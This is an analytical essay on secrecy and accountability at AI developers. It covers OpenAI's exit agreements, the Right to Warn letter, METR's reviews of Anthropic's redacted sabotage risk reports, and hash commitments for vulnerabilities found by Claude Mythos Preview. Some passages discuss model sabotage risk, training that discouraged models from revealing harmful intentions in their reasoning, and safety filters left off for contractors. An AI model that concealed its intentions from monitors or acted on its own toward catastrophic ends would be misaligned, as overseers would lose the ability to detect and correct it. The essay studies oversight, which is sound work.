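Altman responded to Piper's report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. His point that OpenAI had never taken back equity was only a partial defence, because the threat of losing it can keep people quiet.

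Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed it, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Confidentiality obligations stayed in force.

OpenAI was sensible to keep confidentiality agreements while dropping non-disparagement agreements. A confidentiality agreement can protect information that is hazardous to release, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism based entirely on public facts, so the danger of the information can't justify it.

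### What the silence was worth

These terms made it much harder to learn anything from former employees' silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of AI companies have a serious safety problem. Without restrictions, at least one former employee speaks out at 60% of the companies with a problem and at 10% of those without one. If nobody has spoken out about a company, the estimated chance that it has a problem should fall from 20% to 10%. If exit agreements prevent nine in ten of these warnings, the rates of speaking out drop to 6% and 1%, and the same silence should lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%.

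The clause that hid the agreement did further damage, because a listener who did not know about the agreement would have assumed the silence was voluntary and settled on 10%. Outsiders can at least learn from Conjecture's published secrecy policy that its staff are holding something back, but OpenAI's former staff could not safely say even that.

The company's own silence also becomes less informative. A developer that says nothing about a problem, or denies having one, normally risks a former employee contradicting it. That risk is one of the few reasons to trust a reassuring statement that outsiders cannot check. If the company can buy the silence of the people most likely to contradict it, it can stay quiet or deny the problem at little risk.

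Repealing the terms did not fully solve the problem. Someone who had signed might still worry about being left out of a future share sale or losing work elsewhere in the industry. People with mutual agreements were still bound, and outsiders had no list of who they were.

Some criticism became public even before the repeal. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and said that management had no intention of giving his team the resources it had promised, as Fortune (2024) reported. His criticism concerned budgets and priorities, so he could make it without revealing anything that would help someone build or misuse a model.

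### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of them stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it centres on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

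1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
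4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle, the controversial one, is that employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. Once it does, the signatories said, employees should use it first. They also accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

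Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, together with the WilmerHale findings. The hotline met part of the second principle, but the announcement did not mention former employees, regulators or an independent organisation. A hotline run by the company is also poorly suited to reports that the company's leaders are hiding something.

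Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected that disclosing confidential information from a leading AI developer can be dangerous even when the employee means well. He thought the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged important. This objection is serious, and the unilateralist's curse strengthens it. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of wrongly publishing something hazardous, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

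Employees and employers can also sincerely disagree about what is sensitive. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive, and the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If that is accurate, he revealed little that could help an attacker. But he decided for himself what to remove, and an employee who relied on their own judgement in the same way about a biological threat could do real harm.

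An independent organisation with technical expertise would answer much of Achiam's objection, because a second person would have to agree before anything hazardous became public. The letter's weakness is that it does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. The fourth principle permits almost any disclosure the employee sincerely thinks necessary if the employee decides, and almost none if the company does. A fixed deadline would be better. For instance, an employee could go public if the independent organisation had not responded within 90 days, but would still have to leave out technical details that could help someone cause harm.

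### Public warnings in 2026

Two researchers left leading AI companies in February 2026 and publicly explained why. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, both within himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. He described no incident that would let a reader judge whether Anthropic had done anything wrong.

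Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some past severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Sharma was therefore probably free to criticise Anthropic, but not to publish its confidential test results. A reader cannot tell whether he had to leave out something specific he had seen or was expressing a general unease. His letter is reasonable evidence that an informed person was worried, but weak evidence of any particular danger.

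Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons in an essay for the *New York Times*. She argued that advertising would give the company an incentive to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs. Her warning was much easier to assess than Sharma's because the decision she objected to was public. The freedom to explain a resignation publicly is much less useful to an employee whose concern is about an unreleased model.

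At the Musk trial that spring, people who had left earlier made more specific statements. Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI and left in 2024, when it dissolved her team. She testified in May that the company had become more focused on products. Murati had campaigned for Altman's return in 2023 and said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it. But under oath she also accused him of "creating chaos" and at times deceiving her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Employees could have learned very little from her public support about whether the board's accusation was true.

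## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's reviews

In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a redacted report on the danger from its own models. It let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read the full text and judge publicly whether the redactions were justified. METR found them reasonable. Its questions also exposed an error in the report's description of how Anthropic had trained the models, which Anthropic corrected before publication. Unlike the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal, METR published its own account of what it had seen. But METR reviews reports by invitation, and by November 2026 Anthropic was redacting so much that METR thought the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

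### The pilot report

A risk report is a developer's argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic (2025) limited its first report to sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began, was "very low, but not completely negligible". The conclusion also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

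Anthropic wrote the report voluntarily, as Opus 4 fell short of the capability level at which company policy would have required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice. As with GPT-2, it made sense to practise on a model that was probably harmless. But few people expected Opus 4 to cause a catastrophe, so the pilot did not test whether Anthropic would publish an alarming conclusion.

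On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft showing its planned cuts and the text that would replace them. It asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the cuts, without revealing anything confidential. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. They also received a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and permission to talk to Apollo Research, another organisation that had tested an early version of Opus 4.

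Both documents then went through several revisions. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR agreed the risk was low but thought parts of the argument were overconfident.

### METR's verdict on the redactions

Anthropic marked every redaction at the point in the text where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. Readers therefore knew that Anthropic had not quietly trimmed other passages. METR then assessed the redactions on four criteria:

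| Criterion | What METR had to judge | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The general nature and extent of the redactions | Relatively small; they covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the status of internal research |
| Justification | Whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly | The passages fitted the two stated reasons, which were preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information |
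| Balance | Whether the redactions reasonably weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency | They did; disclosure would have brought little benefit to transparency or safety, or done harm |
| Materiality | Whether any redaction mattered to its disagreements with the report | Only two groups of redactions were material to its assessment of the claims |

One of the material redactions was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and better methods by measuring how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to perform equally well. The size of the increase is relevant because part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was not dramatically different from its earlier models, which had been unreliable at complex tasks. The other redaction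 concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

METR thought that Anthropic was right to withhold both, but asked it to summarise them. Anthropic responded by stating in the public report that it had shared this information with METR. The public learned that the evidence existed and who had seen it, but not what it showed. METR explicitly relied on redacted information when it agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1, so readers have to trust METR on that point.

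METR's verdict does not imply that the missing passages were dangerous. METR accepts commercial secrecy as legitimate in its balancing test, and its main explanation was that the details would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors. This improves on OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 because an outsider read the material and reported which parts of the safety argument depended on it.

### The checks behind the verdict

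A reviewer who reads only the developer's report can miss what the developer left out. METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", similar to one it had used with OpenAI for GPT-5. It listed ten assumptions that METR wanted to make, and Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Some concerned whether anything in the training would make test results or the model's written reasoning misleading. Others concerned whether METR had access to the same capabilities, tools and reasoning text as Anthropic's staff.

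In the broadest item, which is probably also the most useful, Anthropic was asked to confirm that it had shared everything a researcher would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities might be. A company can leave an awkward fact out of a report without lying, but it would be lying if it gave this confirmation while knowingly withholding an essential one.

METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, or even which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. Some of the explanations may well have contained trade secrets, but marking each item "confirmed" or "not confirmed" would have revealed much less and shown readers which parts of METR's analysis rested on firm assurances.

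METR also wanted to know whether Anthropic's employees would give the same answers as the company. It asked Anthropic to let employees review the completed checklist, and then asked to interview people who had not yet seen it. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

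One interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew an answer was wrong and would say so, a single interview would reveal the error 20% of the time, while ten would reveal it 89% of the time. Ten interviews might reveal it less often than that if the people who volunteered were unusually happy with the company.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on, such as the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage. This answer is slightly narrower than the question, because an employee might object to a misleading passage that broke no policy. Management would also be unaware of complaints that staff had taken elsewhere or been afraid to make.

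The checklist's clearest success was leading Anthropic to discover that one of its answers was wrong. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. The text is less informative if training has penalised the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The mistaken answer apparently resulted from a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff.

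Anthropic revised the report to acknowledge that training "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their reasoning. The company had moved away from this training practice for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues said that working with both review teams had supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

The mistake resembles the one about type H toxin, since it was apparently sincere and an outsider with access to the evidence exposed it. But METR got its access before publication, and the correction took about two months instead of years. No rule on redactions would have caught the error, because Anthropic did not know that it had anything to disclose. METR had asked for further detail on only five topics, and one of them produced a correction, so at least one of the answers it did not pursue is probably inaccurate too.

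### What METR could not check

Anthropic eventually gave METR some of the methods and figures behind its effective compute estimates, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. One of the few redactions that mattered to the safety argument therefore concealed a number that METR had to take on trust. After the pilot, METR acknowledged that it had also assumed good faith for many other claims, and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review.

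METR had also signed a mutual nondisclosure agreement that required it to let Anthropic review its text before publication. Anthropic made no changes. METR thought the requirement reasonable because the material was so sensitive, and said the process had not altered its conclusions or tone. But only an "informal understanding" limited Anthropic to checking for leaks, and METR's agreement with Anthropic made that understanding easy for the company to honour.

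METR's need for an invitation to its next review threatens its independence more than payment does. A reviewer in that position has some reason to avoid offending the company it reviews, even if it never consciously softens a criticism. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its work, although AI companies give it access to models and free usage. Sam Bowman, the report's lead author, likewise wrote in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic.

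### The reviews of early 2026

Anthropic repeated the arrangement for Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a draft on February 11, 2026 and sent back its review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by March 3, after which METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the earlier review, because it assessed the report as Anthropic had originally written it. Readers could now see what Anthropic had changed in response to METR's criticism, whereas in the pilot they had learned only how many issues an earlier draft had.

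Anthropic gave a reason for each of the five redactions in a footnote. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), four footnotes cited "intellectual property protection" and one cited "public safety reasons". METR said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but that disclosing the redacted passages would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. METR could make these small corrections only because Anthropic had given a separate reason for each redaction, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4.

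A larger gap was the information that Anthropic never put in the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions and received many of the answers in private correspondence, but it did not review whether Anthropic should have published those answers. Unlike redactions, these omissions are not visible to readers.

METR published some of these facts itself. For example, Anthropic had told it that an automated scan of the environments used in training had failed to run on 4% of them, and that one set of experiments had methodological problems. METR said the second disclosure slightly raised its expectation of undetected problems in other experiments. In other cases, the public learned only that a private answer had satisfied METR. METR had wanted more analysis of why the model refused fewer AI safety research tasks than its predecessors. It withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the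 cause, but did not publish the explanation.

Some of METR's criticism was unrelated to secrecy. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 surveyed staff believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's published system card, five of them had originally thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Readers could discover the changed answers without confidential material, but they had to compare two long documents.

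This time, publication review led METR to reword one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since Opus 4.5, and METR disclosed the rewording. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the whole review, which METR hopes to exclude from future agreements. The veto posed less of a risk because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never appeared. By contrast, the companies in METR's later industry-wide report could withdraw without outsiders knowing.

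METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer would not have that evidence for a model that a company uses only internally, and would have to rely more on what the company chose to share.

METR's next review, of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI might automate research and development (R&D), was harsher. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic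 Versus Anthropic*, METR took a similar position in October, when it questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR's willingness to reject the evidence makes its approval elsewhere more valuable. But its four criteria were of little use in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR had no specific redactions to comment on, although the section relied substantially on non-public evidence. Elsewhere in Anthropic's report, the company withheld an entire appendix, including its title. The table of contents lists it only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot even tell which risk it concerns.

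### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. It also promises to minimise redactions, acknowledge each one and try to give a brief reason. It lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as possible reasons, but says the list is not exhaustive. Unlike Conjecture, Anthropic does not rule out redacting facts that would merely damage its reputation.

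The policy requires an outside review only if a report meets both of these conditions:

- **Highly capable model:** Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI R&D. The model must either be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or have plausibly contributed to a "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress.
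- **Significant redaction:** the public version omits so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

Requiring both makes some sense, since outside experts can examine a nearly complete report without special access. But a model might help someone make a biological weapon long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers, and the company could then redact most of its evidence about that danger without having to commission a review.

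Anthropic also makes the decision about the threshold. It has less control over whether a report counts as significantly redacted, because the chief executive, the executive responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a group of trustees who help oversee the company) can each declare that it does. At least 200 employees see the complete report and can object if the public version is misleading. Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns, which gives these employees more freedom than OpenAI's former employees had before May 2024. The Anthropic employees would still have to keep the redacted facts confidential.

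When the policy requires a review, reviewers get fairly strong rights, on much better terms than the general veto of March 2026. Anthropic may withhold text from them only to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. It asks them for public comments within 30 days, covering the same four questions about redactions that METR answered in 2025. They may publish anything that is not confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them.

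The policy is voluntary, though, and separate from any legal duties on redaction. Anthropic amended it four times between late February and early July. One amendment, in April, improved the policy by letting the Trust request an outside review even when the two conditions are not met. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the risk reports for increasing transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

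### Heavier redactions since August 2026

The Trust had not used its new power when Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least use it next time. Anthropic had instead used its own model, Mythos 5, to check the report for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model had access to Anthropic's internal documents, Slack channels and code for the review, which took 24 minutes.

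The model's output described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic's complete redaction of one of the most informative incidents about model alignment and suggested that a more abstract account would have been possible. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not restore the incident. Anthropic had trained the model, so it was not an outside reviewer, and the output acknowledged this conflict of interest. Still, the public learned that the redacted incident was important, which a redaction mark alone would not have revealed.

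The same report corrected an omission in February's. For eleven months, Anthropic had run its contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access. Anthropic had not considered these systems a source of risk in February, and it now raised its assessment of the danger at that time from "very low" to "low". METR's review of the February report had covered only automated R&D, so it was unlikely to find the problem. Anthropic reported no clearly concerning misuse, but said the episode made other undiscovered failures more likely. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since no outsider could have inferred it from the February text.

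In November METR published a much more ambitious study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff had worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News reported that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

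METR explained the terms of its review in a summary that uncutnews.ch republished in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could state whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material, and it could publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

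"We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster. The fear of speeding up others also made MIRI secretive, and it is more plausible for methods that apparently work than for untested ideas. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. News of rapid progress was unlikely to deter investors, and secrecy about its causes protected the company's lead.

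The redactions also mattered more than those in the pilot because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said much of the hidden material allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. One trustworthy reader can report whether a simple redacted fact supports the company's claim, but one reviewer's conclusion is a much poorer substitute for seeing evidence about which experts could reasonably disagree. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which an outsider would most need to predict whether the acceleration will continue. A second reviewer with the same access could at least have shown how far METR's conclusions depended on its own judgement.

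Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings implied that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If Anthropic agrees, and redacts its next risk report as heavily as METR's study was redacted, its policy will require an outside review. McCandlish promised a report on the company's status under that policy. But Anthropic officially decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and it can avoid the requirement by concluding that AI has not yet sped up its research enough.

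## Claude Mythos Preview: hash commitments for unpatched vulnerabilities

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It described only a few because over 99% still had no fix. In place of details, it published 15 hash commitments and promised to release the documents behind them within months. The hashes can eventually prove that Anthropic had those documents in April, but not that the flaws were serious. Software maintainers have since fixed hundreds of flaws that Anthropic reported, which is much better evidence for its claim. It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any of the 15 hashes.

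### The April announcement

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described how a small team spent several weeks asking the model to look for flaws, mainly in open-source software. They reported finding flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw they could describe had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For flaws without a fix, they usually gave only the kind of software affected, such as a smartphone lock screen or a cryptography library.

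Anthropic also did not make the model generally available. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could fix their own products before similar models became common.

The case for secrecy was unusually strong because attackers can immediately use a description of an unfixed flaw, and the software industry already had an accepted way to handle such flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic describes the convention as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. The 90-day deadline stops maintainers from ignoring a report, and the 45 days give users time to install the fix before attackers can study the details.

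Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their vagueness made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published hashes of 15 documents. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within "90 plus 45 days" of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function converts a document of any length into a short value. The same document always gives the same value, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

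Suppose a researcher has found a flaw in one of 1,000 programs and writes the note "The flaw is in program 417." She puts the note through a toy hash function that only produces numbers from 000 to 999. It gives 582, and she publishes that number. Once the program has a fix, she publishes the note, and anyone can put it through the same function and check that it gives 582.

The toy version lacks two properties that a commitment needs: hiding, which means that nobody can work out the note from the number, and binding, which means that the researcher cannot later swap the note for another one that fits the number.

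An attacker can find the hidden note by guessing. There are only 1,000 possible notes, so the attacker hashes each one and keeps those that give 582. On average two notes remain, the right one and one that matches by chance. A function with longer values would make guessing more effective, because only the right note would match. To prevent this, the researcher adds a long random string to the note before hashing it, and keeps the string secret until she reveals the note. If the string has 128 random bits, the attacker has to try about 3.4 × 10^38 strings for each possible note.

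The researcher herself might break the binding. Suppose she wants the option of naming program 88 instead. If she waits until she has published 582, she will need to reword the second note about 1,000 times before a version matches. If she instead writes 30 versions of each note before publishing, she has 900 pairs to compare, and there is about a 59% chance that the two notes in at least one pair give the same number. If two match, she can publish their number and later reveal whichever note suits her.

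A hash function is pre-image resistant if nobody can feasibly find a document that produces a given value, and collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find two documents that produce the same value. The person making a commitment can choose both documents, so binding them to one requires collision resistance. Carlini and colleagues cited only pre-image resistance, and argued "for similar reasons" that they could not substitute a different document later. This gap in their argument makes no practical difference because they used SHA-3-224, for which finding a collision would take about 2^112 (5 × 10^33) attempts, far more than any computer can make.

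They did not mention random padding either. A technical report is nearly impossible to guess word for word, even for someone who knows about the flaw, so the hashes probably hide their contents well. Still, padding would have been easy to add and would have removed the doubt.

### What the 15 hashes can prove

If Anthropic publishes a document that matches one of the hashes, outsiders will know that this exact document existed by April 7. Anthropic could not have written it later, when another researcher announced the same flaw, or turned a vague suspicion into a precise report after that date.

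Until then the hash proves almost nothing. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues conceded that the committed files "could be empty". Outsiders can rule this out, because every empty file has the same SHA-3-224 hash, which begins 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes matches it. But they can't distinguish the hash of a real report from the hash of a file containing one sentence of nonsense.

Even a released document that matched its hash would not necessarily be true. Someone would still have to test the flaw on the software and then judge how much harm it could do. The hash also cannot show whether a model or a person found the flaw.

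The 15 hashes also cannot show what the other findings were like, because Anthropic chose which findings to include. If only 1% of 3,000 findings were spectacular, those 30 would be enough to fill the list twice. The list contains seven written reports and eight demonstrations of flaws, and at least one report and one demonstration concern the same flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, so the 15 hashes don't represent 15 separate flaws.

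Someone who makes many commitments can also mislead people by revealing only the ones that proved correct. A football fan could publish 48 hashes, each committing to a different World Cup winner, and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic guarded against this by promising to release all 15 documents, so outsiders should be more suspicious if it releases only a few.

The blogger thinkingaides, in *Phase Shift*, counted the hashes among the reasons to take the announcement seriously, along with the team's admissions of failure. The admissions were better evidence. For example, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model found flaws in the Linux kernel but could not exploit them remotely, a limitation they could have left out. An organisation with no vulnerabilities to report could have published 15 hashes just as easily, but the promise to reveal what they stood for by a deadline should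 have made a bluff less likely.

### The public ledger

By May 22 Anthropic had set up a public dashboard to track the flaws it was reporting in open-source software. It includes a ledger with one hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries on November 2. The rest of the dashboard has grown too:

| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
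| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |

Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November and fixed 629 of the flaws.

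Each entry reveals more as the finding moves through the disclosure process. Google's Project Zero team, which since July 2025 has announced within a week that it has reported a flaw, reveals different facts at the same stage:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, within a week of its report | Vendor, product, report date and deadline |
| Anthropic's ledger, before the report | Hash and commitment date |
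| Anthropic's ledger, after the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| Anthropic's ledger, after the disclosure window closes | Also the project, type of flaw, identifier and, normally, the record behind the hash |

Project Zero's notices are easier to contradict than Anthropic's hashes. If Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw in macOS, Apple can reply that it received nothing, but nobody can contradict a hash until Anthropic reveals what was hashed. However, Anthropic has a better reason to hide the product's name. Announcing that a small video library has a critical flaw would help attackers with a similar AI model much more than a notice about macOS does. Anthropic's ledger does include severity, which Schneier had found lacking in Project Zero's notices.

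Outsiders can check an opened entry by downloading its record, applying the SHA-3-512 hash function and comparing the result with the hash in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each structured record contains the flaw's description, location, severity ratings and other details. Anthropic does not list random padding among the contents, but the free text makes a complete record hard to guess.

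### Commitment dates and withdrawn entries

The hash does not prove the commitment date listed next to it, so the date is only as reliable as any other statement by Anthropic. The company warns that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

Anthropic claimed more for the ledger at first than it did later. In May, it said the hashes could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing its content. Its *Disclosure ledger* likewise said that Anthropic publishes each hash immediately after outside validation, as "proof of possession". By November, Anthropic promised only that readers could check the details it published later against the hashes. This weaker claim is more accurate, but the company's notes on changes between updates don't mention it, although they cover corrected dates and totals.

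The dates matter because other people find the same flaws, but a commitment date taken from Anthropic's records cannot establish who found a flaw first. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, noticed several cases in which a fix seemed to predate Anthropic's report, so the maintainers might have found those flaws independently. In another case, the security company Aisle found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

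Anthropic publishes a checksum with each version of the dashboard, but on the same website. It could regularly post the checksum somewhere it does not control. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, unintentionally did something similar by copying the May 22 totals into an email to a public security mailing list, so people could now notice if Anthropic altered them.

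Anthropic promises never to remove a hash from the ledger, but it can mark an entry as withdrawn. It may do so because the finding was wrong or already known, or because an edit to the record produced a new hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, the ledger keeps only the entry's hash and commitment date. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has withdrawn a commitment, but they cannot tell whether it made an honest correction or dropped an embarrassing mistake.

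A similar category covers duplicates, where Anthropic committed to the same flaw twice. In November it found so many duplicates among its reported findings that three of its totals fell from the previous month's, including the total number reported. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining the fall, since a company interested only in impressive numbers could have kept counting the duplicates.

### What outside triage covers

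Outside firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed findings to be real flaws. The reviewed findings were 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, about one in six. In April Anthropic was sending the most severe findings for review first, so the reviewed ones may not resemble the rest. Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first. Some of these maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may include false alarms.

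The six firms work for Anthropic, and the public sees their verdicts through Anthropic's dashboard. METR, by contrast, publishes its own reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The firms' work is still useful because they reproduce each flaw before confirming it, and a maintainer would soon complain if they kept confirming flaws that weren't real.

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. They suggested that if this rate held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical flaws. By November, the dashboard's comparison covered 1,868 findings, and exact agreement was 88.0%.

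The overall rate is close to perfect, but the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of the models' 302 critical ratings. They downgraded most of the others to high. The firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 findings high or critical, which makes the original claim of thousands of such flaws plausible but does not confirm it, particularly since the November figures include findings by newer models.

### Late disclosures and flaws with no deadline

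About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity counted 27 revealed findings. Another 10 had passed the 90-day limit but were still unrevealed, and 168 more would reach it within a month. He also complained that Anthropic's policy was inconsistent. In one place the company said it aimed to share details after 90 days or when a fix appeared, whichever came first, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a fix. Anthropic could also grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who was making progress, or change the deadline in extenuating circumstances.

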